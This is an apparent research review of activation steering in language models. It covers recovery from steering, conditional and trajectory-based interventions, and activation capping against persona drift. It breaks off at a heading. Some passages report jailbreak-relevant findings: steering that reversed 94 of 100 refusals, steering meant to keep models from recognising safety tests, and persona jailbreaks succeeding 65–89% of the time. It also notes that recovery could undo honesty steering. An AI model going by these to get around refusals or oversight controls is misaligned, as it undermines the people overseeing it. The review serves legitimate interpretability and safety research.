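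In 4,877 steered responses, Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of the time and improved its answer 3.8% of the time, so about half of the restarts helped. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved their answers in under 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. Even a true rate of 0.04% would have produced about three restarts in that many trials, so steering caused the restarts, at least indirectly.

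The gap between models may not be due to size alone. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 of 80, partly because recovery was easier to interpret there. That left 47 layers after the steering layer, compared with only 13 in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's features also came from layer 50 instead of layer 33, but this mismatch doesn't explain the recovery. With vectors computed at layer 33 from random Wikipedia articles, the model improved its answer in 3.6% of 278 responses, almost the same rate as with the layer 50 features.

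### Why recovery peaks at intermediate strength

Features need different steering strengths to change an answer. For each feature, the researchers searched for the strength at which the first attempt scored 30 on average. Answers stay on topic far below this threshold and become repetitive or meaningless far above it.

A restart can help only if the answer has gone off topic and the model is still coherent enough to correct it. Suppose a weak vector derails 10% of answers and the model recovers from 10% of those, or 1% of all answers. A medium vector derails 60% and the model recovers from 6% of those, or 3.6% of all answers. A strong vector derails 95%, but the model recovers from only 0.5% of those, or about 0.5% of all answers. The overall recovery rate is highest for the medium vector, even though the model recovers from a smaller share of derailed answers as the vector gets stronger.

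To measure the peak, McKenzie and colleagues tried ten steering strengths, applying each one equally to all features. Restarts peaked at 2.7% of responses and successful restarts at 1.0%, both at a strength slightly below the average threshold. These rates are lower than in the main experiment because a single strength is too strong for some features and too weak for others. Each strength was tested on only about 226 responses, so the peaks represent roughly six restarts and two successful ones. The experiment therefore supports the general shape of the curve but is too small to locate the peak exactly.

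### Whether the model returns to an attractor

This recovery differs from that of the sentiment networks, whose states returned to their line attractor after a push had ended. Here the push continues. Under a constant push, a displacement that would otherwise decay levels off rather than growing and then shrinking, as the two-unit network showed. For a model to recover under an unchanging push, something else has to change during the answer, and the obvious candidate is the text written so far.

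The model also doesn't seem to return fully to its unsteered state. The reference to Snell's law came after the restart, and a group of features associated with off-topic text remained about twice as active after restarts as in normal answers. McKenzie and colleagues did not measure whether the activations moved back towards those of an unsteered run, which is needed to test the attractor reading properly.

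### The restart as a response to text

To test whether text alone could trigger a restart, the researchers began Llama 3.3 70B's answers with the off-topic openings of steered answers, then let the model continue without steering.

| Condition | Responses | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500-character opening | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100-character opening | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
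| Unsteered, 1,500-character opening | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000-character opening | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same prompts | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

The unsteered model restarted with only the off-topic text to react to, so such text is enough to trigger a restart. The model need not detect the vector itself to produce the results in this experiment.

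The table also suggests that steering makes restarts rarer and less successful, but that comparison is less reliable because every unsteered run began with off-topic text, while some steered runs may have stayed on topic and had nothing to correct. A better comparison would continue the same off-topic opening with and without steering.

If steering does suppress restarts, an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) offers a possible reason. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's answer. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for that word into the activations before it, the model said the word was intentional. Similarly, a model might treat off-topic text as intended rather than as a mistake if steering has already pointed its activations towards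 that topic.

A response to text could also explain why the 70B model recovers more often than the others. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested unsteered models by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui's "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's answer instead of the user's message. A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 20% has a blind spot of 75%. Across three datasets, the blind spot was 83% to 97% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% to 69% for Llama 3.3 70B.

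Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found a similar gap with a different method. They changed a number, an operator or a phrase in the first 100 tokens of a model's solution to a school mathematics problem and let the model continue. Llama 3.3 70B got 43% of the problems right, compared with 12% for Gemma 2 27B. Both models got over 90% right when their solutions were left unchanged. Llama 3.3 70B is therefore better than Gemma 2 27B at noticing and fixing errors in its own text, even when nobody steers it.

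### Staying on topic after the restart

The text might also explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, since an answer that has just returned to fractions is likely to continue with fractions. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recovery episodes. They gave the model an on-topic opening as long as the text after the original restart, then let it continue under steering. The continuations scored 30.4 on average, compared with 8.7 for steered answers without an opening and 54.5 for the text the model originally wrote after restarting.

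On-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half could come from internal processes that resist the vector, but it could also come from how the texts were selected. An episode counted as recovery only if the second attempt beat the first, so the original texts were selected for success, while the continuations after the on-topic opening were new samples. The researchers could remove this selection effect by generating fresh continuations from each restart phrase.

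The wording of the restart may also matter. The on-topic openings included no admission of error, and wording that signals a mistake has a strong effect on its own. When Tsui added just "Wait" after an error, the blind spot shrank by 89% on average across 14 models.

### Features, instructions and training

McKenzie and colleagues looked for internal causes of recovery by pairing unsteered answers with the wrong questions. They found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting randomly chosen features with similar activity to zero reduced neither rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, although most restarts happen without them.

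This result is compatible with the text explanation. The researchers found the features by comparing unsteered texts, so the features may be part of how the model detects that an answer doesn't fit its question. About half of them showed no clear preference for off-topic text or were more active in on-topic text, so they are not a clean detector of off-topic text. On 20 new prompts, removing either group seemed to reduce recovery, but the counts were small, with 12 successful restarts in 239 responses before removal and 7 to 9 after. An earlier version of the paper described the ablation as evidence for dedicated consistency-checking circuits. The later version adds the text controls and doesn't make that claim.

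An instruction had a much larger effect than removing the features. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still failed, so the instruction made the model try more often without making each attempt more likely to succeed.

McKenzie and colleagues got a similar result from training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers in which a model goes off topic and then corrects itself. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. The researchers did not steer the model during training. Doing so might have taught it to recover while being steered.

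Detecting a vector doesn't guarantee resistance to it either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training. They steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than in the same models before training, partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

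### Consequences for safety steering

A model that recovers from steering could resist an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could also undo steering towards honesty or caution. The controls provide no evidence that recovery depends on whether the steering is harmful. It seems to depend more on whether the resulting text fits the prompt. If so, recovery would be least likely when steering makes the model do what the user asked, because a compliant answer is on topic even when the request is harmful. This may be why Yang and colleagues could reverse 94 of 100 refusals in a reasoning model.

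Herbster and colleagues used a fixed vector to steer Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty under a prompt that demanded deception, and its honesty score rose from 24 to 75. Recovery should be more likely in this setting, because honest text conflicts with the instructions, but any recovery was too weak to cancel most of the effect.

McKenzie and colleagues tested only vectors unrelated to the task, and resistance to those may be weak evidence of resistance to relevant ones. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compared pushes along a direction that encodes the model's eventual answer with pushes along directions perpendicular to it. The larger models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, resisted the perpendicular pushes better than the smaller models, but pushes along the answer direction worked about equally well in all the models.

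The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that the range of steering strengths between too weak and too strong will narrow until steering fails. It is mainly about steering that stops a model from recognising safety tests as tests. In a small experiment, the author tried to make Gemma 3 models call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. This differs from the recovery McKenzie and colleagues observed, and the author suspects that larger models store such facts more redundantly. The test also used only one simple kind of vector, so it is little evidence about better steering methods.

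Reasoning models may recover more often, since they question their own text far more. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, replaced a step in the reasoning of nine such models with unrelated or false text. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after a phrase such as "Wait", and the larger ones recovered better. When they inserted up to five wrong steps, with room to reason after each, the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy. A steering vector acts on every token, so the model has no such room to reason undisturbed.

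The 3.8% rate also excludes answers that returned to the topic with no explicit acknowledgment. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect these silent recoveries with a second automatic judge, but dropped it because it reported recovery where a human rater found little. The total amount of recovery is therefore unknown, even in the one model where it was common enough to study.

The restarts are evidence against the idea that repeating a push at every token is enough to keep a model on a new course. They do not show that following the whole trajectory would work better, because the researchers kept the strength of the push constant before and after each restart. To test this directly, researchers could strengthen the push only when a restart phrase appears and compare the results with those from equally large increases at random moments.

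## Interventions that wait for a signal

A researcher can prepare steering vectors in advance and use a signal to determine when to add them, or how strongly, instead of adding them at every token with the same strength. The signal may be a word in the text, the model's uncertainty, a second model's prediction or the position of the activation. Some methods respond to an arithmetic error, and some insert text instead of a vector when a safety monitor raises an alarm. These methods test the conditioning claim more directly than the experiments described so far.

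### Fixed vectors for reasoning habits

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (June 2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues steered reasoning habits such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models solved 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each habit. The vector for each habit was the mean activation on its labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, minus the mean over the whole dataset. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made the habit more common and subtracting it made the habit rarer.

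The researchers measured how often the models backtracked, not whether they solved more problems. Backtracking helps after a wrong step but wastes effort after a right one, so a vector that makes models backtrack more often everywhere may not improve accuracy.

### What keyword matching puts into a vector

A common way to find examples of such habits is to search the reasoning for words like "wait" or "verify". Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether these words mark places where the model reliably reflects. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's solutions to 100 problems and found 541 places where a keyword suggested reflection or a change of approach. They then had the model continue ten times from the text just before each place. The behaviour returned at least eight times at only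 36 places, so the other 93.3% failed the test. It never returned at 292 places, and the average rate of return was 16.7%.

Zhuang and colleagues describe the activation at such a place as

h = zδ + μ + ε

where δ is the direction of the behaviour, μ reflects the context and ε is noise. The variable z is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 if the keyword is a coincidence. If z is 1 with probability p, averaging leaves pδ, which here is about a sixth of δ. Rescaling the vector afterwards doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise equally.

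Keeping only the 36 stable places raises the average rate to about 0.9, which makes the signal 5.4 times as large. But the average now covers a fifteenth as many places, so its noise is also about 3.9 times as large, if the noise is independent. If δ has length 6 and the noise in the full average has length 1, the cosine between the vector and δ rises only from 0.71 to 0.81.

The dilution may also be milder than one-sixth. A classifier trained to separate keyword places from ordinary steps averaged 0.94 confidence on the most stable places and 0.72 on the least stable. If the unstable places contained almost no trace of the behaviour, the classifier's confidence on them should be near 0.5.

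Filtering still raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 42.6% with a vector from all the places and 49.6% with a vector from the 36 stable places. Vectors from 36 randomly chosen places averaged 42.5%, so the gain didn't come from using fewer examples. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with the ordinary keyword vector and 78.4% with a filtered vector from which the researchers had also removed question-specific directions.

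These runs all subtracted the vector to suppress reflection, and did so only at paragraphs where a keyword appeared. The unsteered model scored 18.2% under the shorter token limit, so many of its errors came from running out of tokens. Steering may therefore help mostly by making the model finish within the limit.

### Strength that fades with time

Xie reduced steering strength on a schedule that doesn't depend on the model's state. At high constant strength, a sparse autoencoder feature for reasoning made Gemma 2 2B write "Since Since Since". The schedule avoids this by steering most strongly at the start. With ω = 0.5 and k = 3, a strength of 400 falls to 50 after two tokens and to about 3 after eight.

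The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Difference in means | 13.0% | 58.7% |
| Opening word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B), no steering | 16.4% | 58.2% |
| Autoencoder feature, decaying strength | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| Opening word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B), no steering | 18.4% | 51.6% |
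| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

Starting the answer with a suitable word worked about as well as steering, which suggests that the vectors helped mainly by changing how the answer began. This fits the mediation claim and gives little reason to think that the exact shape of the schedule matters after the first words.

A preset intervention also can't skip the problems that a model would have solved without it. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, steering with the difference in means lowered the 9B model's accuracy from 64.7% to 56.0%.

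### Timing taken from a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, wanted to know what a base model, trained only to predict text, lacks compared with a reasoning model built from it. They constructed a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model decides when to steer it:

1. The reasoning model answers 12,102 questions, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence.
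2. They train a very small sparse autoencoder on these averages. It has only 5 to 15 features, at most three of which can be active at once, so each has to represent a broad kind of reasoning step. Another language model names them, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Case-by-Case Evaluation".
3. They run the base model over the reasoning model's solutions to a separate set of questions and mark every position where its most likely next token differs from the one in the solution. The autoencoder assigns each marked position to a category c.
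4. They optimise one vector v(c) per category, so that adding it makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. A small network, trained together with the vectors, sets the strength α(h, c) from the base model's activation h.
5. On a new question, both models predict every token. Where they agree, the hybrid writes that token. Where they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model predicts the token with h' = h + α(h, c) v(c).

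In one example, the steered 32-billion-parameter model first calculated a maximum of 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific values and reached the correct answer of 17.

The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table compares three hybrids on MATH-500, all using Qwen2.5-32B as the base model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own correct answers, while distillation trains it to imitate another model's solutions.

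| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap across three mathematics benchmarks for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. The paper reports an average recovery of 11% for distilled models, but this appears to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

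Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. In the first version of the paper, released in October 2025, they had concluded that reasoning models in general mainly learn when to use existing skills.

The contrast at 32 billion parameters is convincing because the base model and the prompt were the same. The exact percentages are less certain because the base models received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Xie's results show that a single opening word can help a base model a lot, so better prompting might close part of the gap without steering.

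The gap is also uncertain for the smallest distilled model, which scored 93.4% on MATH-500 here but 60.8% in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, despite their larger token limit. The two groups used different prompts, sampling and grading.

Low recovery for distilled models might also be due to poor categories or vectors rather than missing skills. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled pair, 82% of the steering on MATH-500 was toward restating the problem, which is probably not what the base model needed most.

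### Whether the timing matters

In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, Venhoff and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both. Steering at random positions recovered 28% in the larger model and −8% in the smaller one, where it did worse than the base model. Choosing a random category at the right positions recovered 20% to 28%. Both models did worse with random vectors of the same length than with no steering.

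This is good evidence for the conditioning claim, since random timing rules out the explanation that steering helped only because it was applied rarely. The test is imperfect because the researchers had trained the vectors only for positions where the two models disagree, and they didn't compare the hybrid with a single vector optimised for use at every token.

A more serious objection is that the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model. In practice, it could answer the question itself, and its signal may carry information about the solution. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, used so rarely, can't convey the answer. But each choice among 15 vectors can convey up to 3.9 bits, so 30 steered tokens could convey over 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The vectors probably don't convey answers, but their small number doesn't rule it out.

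*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, four pairs in all, and found that the two models in a pair ranked different tokens first at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's first choice ranked between second and third on average in the base model's list. Knowing that the base model's first choice is wrong is therefore often almost enough to identify the right one.

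Akgül and colleagues then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, as it must under greedy decoding, because the resulting text is the trained model's own. When they instead replaced tokens wherever the base model was uncertain, without checking for disagreement, accuracy matched the trained model's in one model pair, came close in another and improved on the base model's in the other two. The base model's uncertainty can therefore determine much of the timing of interventions, though the trained model still supplied the replacement tokens in this test.

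Interventions triggered by uncertainty will miss some important positions. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), found that one form of reinforcement learning also changed predictions that the base model had been confident about. Training on example solutions changed predictions at far more positions than reinforcement learning did, which may be why Venhoff and colleagues had to steer more tokens for distilled models and still recovered less.

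### Timing from the model's own uncertainty

*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model while the steered model runs. The researchers prepare the steering directions from 200 mathematics problems. At uncertain points between reasoning steps, the model writes 32 possible next steps, and another language model judges which ones make progress. Each direction runs from the average activation of the unhelpful steps to the activation of a helpful one. The researchers then group similar starting states into regions and store several typical directions for each region.

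On a new problem, the method measures uncertainty before each step as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. If the entropy exceeds the 80th percentile of entropies in the preparation data, the method finds the nearest region, picks one of that region's vectors at random and applies it throughout the next step. The strength equals the entropy's percentile as a fraction, so it ranges from 0.8 to 1.

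This raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition, from 42.5% to 48.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 53.3% (16 problems) to 66.7% (20 problems). Qwen3-14B's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 70.6% to 74.6%.

Zhang and colleagues removed four components one at a time and found that matching the vector to the current state mattered most. Without it, the share of problems solved within four attempts fell by up to 5% in relative terms. This supports using the current state to choose the steering direction as well as the timing.

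### Persona drift and a limit on activations

Safety problems can also appear partway through a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how chat models move away from their usual helpful persona. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. The Assistant Axis is another difference in means, the mean activation of the ordinary assistant minus the mean over the roles the model fully adopted.

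They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and a user played by another model. The activations stayed near the assistant's usual position on the axis when the topic was coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one of the worst cases, Llama encouraged a simulated user who expressed suicidal thoughts.

The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and less on the accumulation of small shifts that the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous answer. A line attractor would show the reverse pattern, because each input sets the size of the movement and the position depends on everything before it. Earlier answers still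 had an indirect effect, because they influenced what the user wrote next. Ordinary requests could even bring the model back. After a prompt made Qwen play a corrupt information broker, a series of how-to questions returned it to the assistant's range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

If the position depends mainly on the latest message, a method that checks only the current activation may be enough. Lu and colleagues use activation capping:

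h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. This resembles the target method of Herbster and colleagues, except that an activation below τ moves only as far as τ. Lu and colleagues applied it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% across 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts, with no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the answers harmful. These results also somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and the limit.

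Capping probably changes many ordinary activations as well as unusual ones, because the chosen limit is close to the average for the ordinary assistant. That limit is the 25th percentile of positions in a mixture of assistant and role-play answers. A fixed push towards the assistant also reduced harmful answers, so a fair test of the conditioning claim would compare how the two methods affect capability when their rates of harmful answers are equal.

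The jailbreak prompts impose a persona from the start, so they don't test whether a model's persona shifts during a conversation. To test this, Lu and colleagues replayed the user messages from a few conversations to the capped models. The models stopped endorsing delusions and suggested that isolated users seek contact with other people. These examples are encouraging, but a real user would have responded to the changed answers.

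Lu and colleagues tested no reasoning models and turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 newer models in long coding sessions and found that some reasoning models drifted strongly and others weakly, as did non-reasoning models. Coding kept the models stable in Lu and colleagues' shorter conversations, so session length may matter. A single reminder in the text largely restored the usual assistant manner without monitoring or access to activations.

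## Holding a solution to a reference path

Sun and colleagues average the activations of many correct solutions at each step, then steer a new solution back toward that average whenever it strays too far. The average provides a target for each step, whereas a trigger such as uncertainty can only show when to steer.

The experiments used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the chat version and a distilled reasoning model. The problems came from GSM8K, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Numbered markers separated the steps in each solution, and another marker came before the final answer.

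### Step-specific regions

For each step and layer, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the activations just before that step from those before all other steps. The classifiers for Step 1 were over 99% accurate at every layer. For Step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at the first layer and passed 90% only after layer 6. The steps therefore occupy separate regions of activation space, and these regions become easier to tell apart deeper in the network.

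Classifiers trained on one version of the model were over 90% accurate on the others in nearly all cases, so the regions exist before reasoning training. Reasoning training mainly affected the end of the solution. At the first layer, the classifier for the final answer marker was over 99% accurate in the distilled model, compared with 80% in the chat version.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the regions only reflect counting, since a model that has written "Step 3:" must keep count to write "Step 4:". They removed the formatting instruction and took activations at paragraph breaks, line breaks or sentence ends in answers without numbered steps. At the best layer, the original classifiers were still at least 84% accurate for every step, while classifiers trained on shuffled labels were 59% accurate.

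The regions therefore don't depend on the markers, but they may depend on how much text the model has written, because later steps follow more text. Accuracy can also be misleading for rare steps. If 10% of activations precede Step 5, a classifier that correctly labels 84% of those and 84% of the rest will be wrong in nearly two-thirds of its Step 5 predictions.

### Late differences between correct and incorrect solutions

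In the chat version, correct and incorrect solutions moved about the same distance at the start, but incorrect ones moved less at the end. The average distance between the activations before Step 1 and Step 2 was 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. Between the last step and the answer marker, it was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones.

Sun and colleagues trained another classifier to predict from such activations whether the final answer would be correct. They report its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. If three correct solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct solution scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on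 how common errors are, so when errors are rare, most of the solutions that a high-AUC classifier flags as wrong can still be correct.

The AUC averaged 0.83 across layers and peaked at 0.87 with features from the end of the solution, but averaged about 0.63 with features from the first two steps. The number of steps alone gave an AUC of 0.65, so length explains little of the signal in the end-of-solution features.

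The late features include the activation just before the answer marker, when the model has written every step. The classifier can therefore flag an error before the model states its answer, but by then most chances to prevent the error have passed.

The paper's appendix doesn't support the claim on Sun and colleagues' project page that correctness lies in "the trajectory, not the destination". Over three random seeds, the activation before the answer marker gave an AUC of 0.859 on its own and 0.853 when combined with the movement from the last step, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

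The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It fell to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the prompt didn't ask for numbered steps. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* argues that some of the original signal may come from the difficulty of the question.

### Intervening when the classifier predicts an error

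Sun and colleagues used the classifier to decide whether to intervene just before the final answer. In four versions, they inserted either the word "Step" or a sentence such as "Wait, let me double check" to make the model continue. In two others, they steered the model away from finishing by subtracting a fixed vector from its activations. This vector was the average difference between activations before the answer marker and those before earlier steps.

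The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points. The classifier flagged 12.3% of problems. The last column is calculated rather than measured, because intervening on a random 12.3% of problems would produce, on average, 12.3% of the change from intervening on all of them.

| Intervention | All problems | Flagged problems | Random 12.3% (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 | −0.20 |
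| Insert "Let me double-check…" | −11.70 | +0.23 | −1.44 |
| Insert "Wait…" | −30.50 | −0.68 | −3.75 |
| Insert "Hmm…" | −36.00 | −0.61 | −4.43 |
| Fixed vector, last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 | +0.06 |
| Fixed vector, middle five layers | +0.38 | +0.76 | +0.05 |

Choosing problems with the classifier beat the expected result of random choice in every row, which supports the conditioning claim. But random choice is easy to beat here. An intervention can spoil only answers that would have been correct, so any signal that picks out hard questions will limit the damage. The paper describes improvements of up to 35.4 points "relative to always-on" intervention, but with "Hmm" and "Wait" the model still did worse than with no intervention.

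Inserting "Step" corrected 26 of the 90 incorrect solutions that the classifier flagged, but made 14 correct ones incorrect. The net gain of 12 problems out of 1,319 is the 0.91 points in the table. The classifier flagged 12.3% of the test set, or about 162 problems, so about 72 of the flagged solutions must have been correct before the intervention. It made about a fifth of those incorrect.

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports the same trade-off for activation steering, which corrected some answers but made others wrong. To address this, the paper uses a classifier to predict failure from the prompt's activations alone, before any reasoning, and steers only if failure is predicted. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, so a trigger can be useful without tracking the reasoning.

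### Errors that a push cannot correct

Steering may fail to correct an error even when the error's exact location is known. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions where the model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and subtracted a direction that favours minus.

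In Llama 3.3 70B, this intervention flipped the sign in 13 of 14 new calculus errors where the model had wrongly written a minus. Random directions of matched size had no effect. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the researchers could locate the decision equally well, but the same intervention flipped almost no signs. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contribute to the sign, and they favour the chosen sign by a much larger margin than in Llama.

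The vector also changed the sign in answers where the minus was correct, making them wrong, so using it safely requires knowing that the model has made an error.

A vector for correctness itself would avoid this problem, but Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, failed to find one that worked. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle that lets the model go back and try another route. By the end of a solution, linear classifiers predicted correctness with an AUC of about 0.94. They then steered attention heads with classifier directions, differences in means and vectors optimised to produce correct answers. In a comparison on 256 problems, the best intervention corrected five answers and spoiled three. Steering before every arithmetic step changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

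### How the reference path works

The main method of Sun and colleagues uses a different target at each step:

1. Record the final-layer activation before each step marker in correct training solutions.
2. Reduce each activation to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Call the result z_j at step j.
3. Average z_j over the correct solutions to get μ_j. The sequence μ_1, μ_2 and so on is the reference path, which the paper calls the ideal trajectory.
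4. Use held-out solutions to choose thresholds for each step, trading missed errors against unnecessary interventions.
5. While the model solves a new problem, measure the local deviation δ_j = ‖z_j − μ_j‖ before each step, and keep a running sum D_j of these deviations.
6. If δ_j or D_j exceeds its threshold, push the activation towards μ_j along the 32 main directions, with a strength set by α.

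For an example with two dimensions instead of 128, suppose the thresholds at every step are 3 for the local deviation and 4.5 for the running sum.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path μ_j | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (7, 2) |
| New solution z_j | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | (9, 2) |
| Local deviation δ_j | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Running sum D_j | 1 | 3 | 5 |

No single deviation exceeds 3, but the running sum passes 4.5 at Step 3. With α = 0.5, the method moves the activation halfway to the reference path, from (9, 2) to (8, 2). A second solution might match the path at Step 1 and then jump to (7, 4) at Step 2. Its local deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is above 3, so the method moves the activation to (5.5, 2) at that step. The two pushes are (−1, 0) and (−1.5, −2), whereas a fixed vector would give both solutions the same push.

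### How many problems it solved

The gains depended on how many steps the model took without steering. Accuracy on six-step problems rose from 75.44% to 83.04%, and on seven-step problems from 67.69% to 75.38%. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer. At least 97% of answers that had been correct stayed correct.

The paper and its appendix give percentages but not the number of problems in each group. The smallest six-step group that fits both percentages has 171 problems, with 129 correct before steering and 142 after. The smallest seven-step group has 65 problems, with 44 correct before and 49 after. If the groups are these sizes, steering gained 13 six-step problems and 5 seven-step problems, which would raise accuracy on the full test set by about 1.4 points, leaving aside solutions with eight or more steps.

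If at least 97% of correct answers stayed correct, steering spoiled at most 3 of the 129, so it corrected between 13 and 16. The six-step gain is unlikely to be chance. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 3, in either direction, would occur about once in 230 trials. For seven steps, even the most favourable split is five corrected and none spoiled, and a split that uneven in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16.

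The paper's timing figures imply about two pushes per problem, but it reports no test of whether the pushes after the first are needed. Researchers could test this by applying only the first push and checking whether accuracy rises as much as it does with repeated correction.

It is also unclear how the pushes affect the reasoning. The reference path lies in the final layer. Later tokens use keys and values computed from the outputs of earlier layers, so a push on the final layer's output can affect the rest of the solution only by changing the next token. If Sun and colleagues also steer in that layer, each push acts just as the model is about to write "Step" and can only make it write something else, such as more of the current step or the final answer marker.

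In that case, the method may mostly change when a step or a solution ends instead of correcting the calculation directly. Researchers could check how often the pushes change the next token, then insert the changed tokens into an unsteered run. If the gains remained, the text would account for the whole effect, as the mediation claim predicts.

### The missing comparison with a fixed vector

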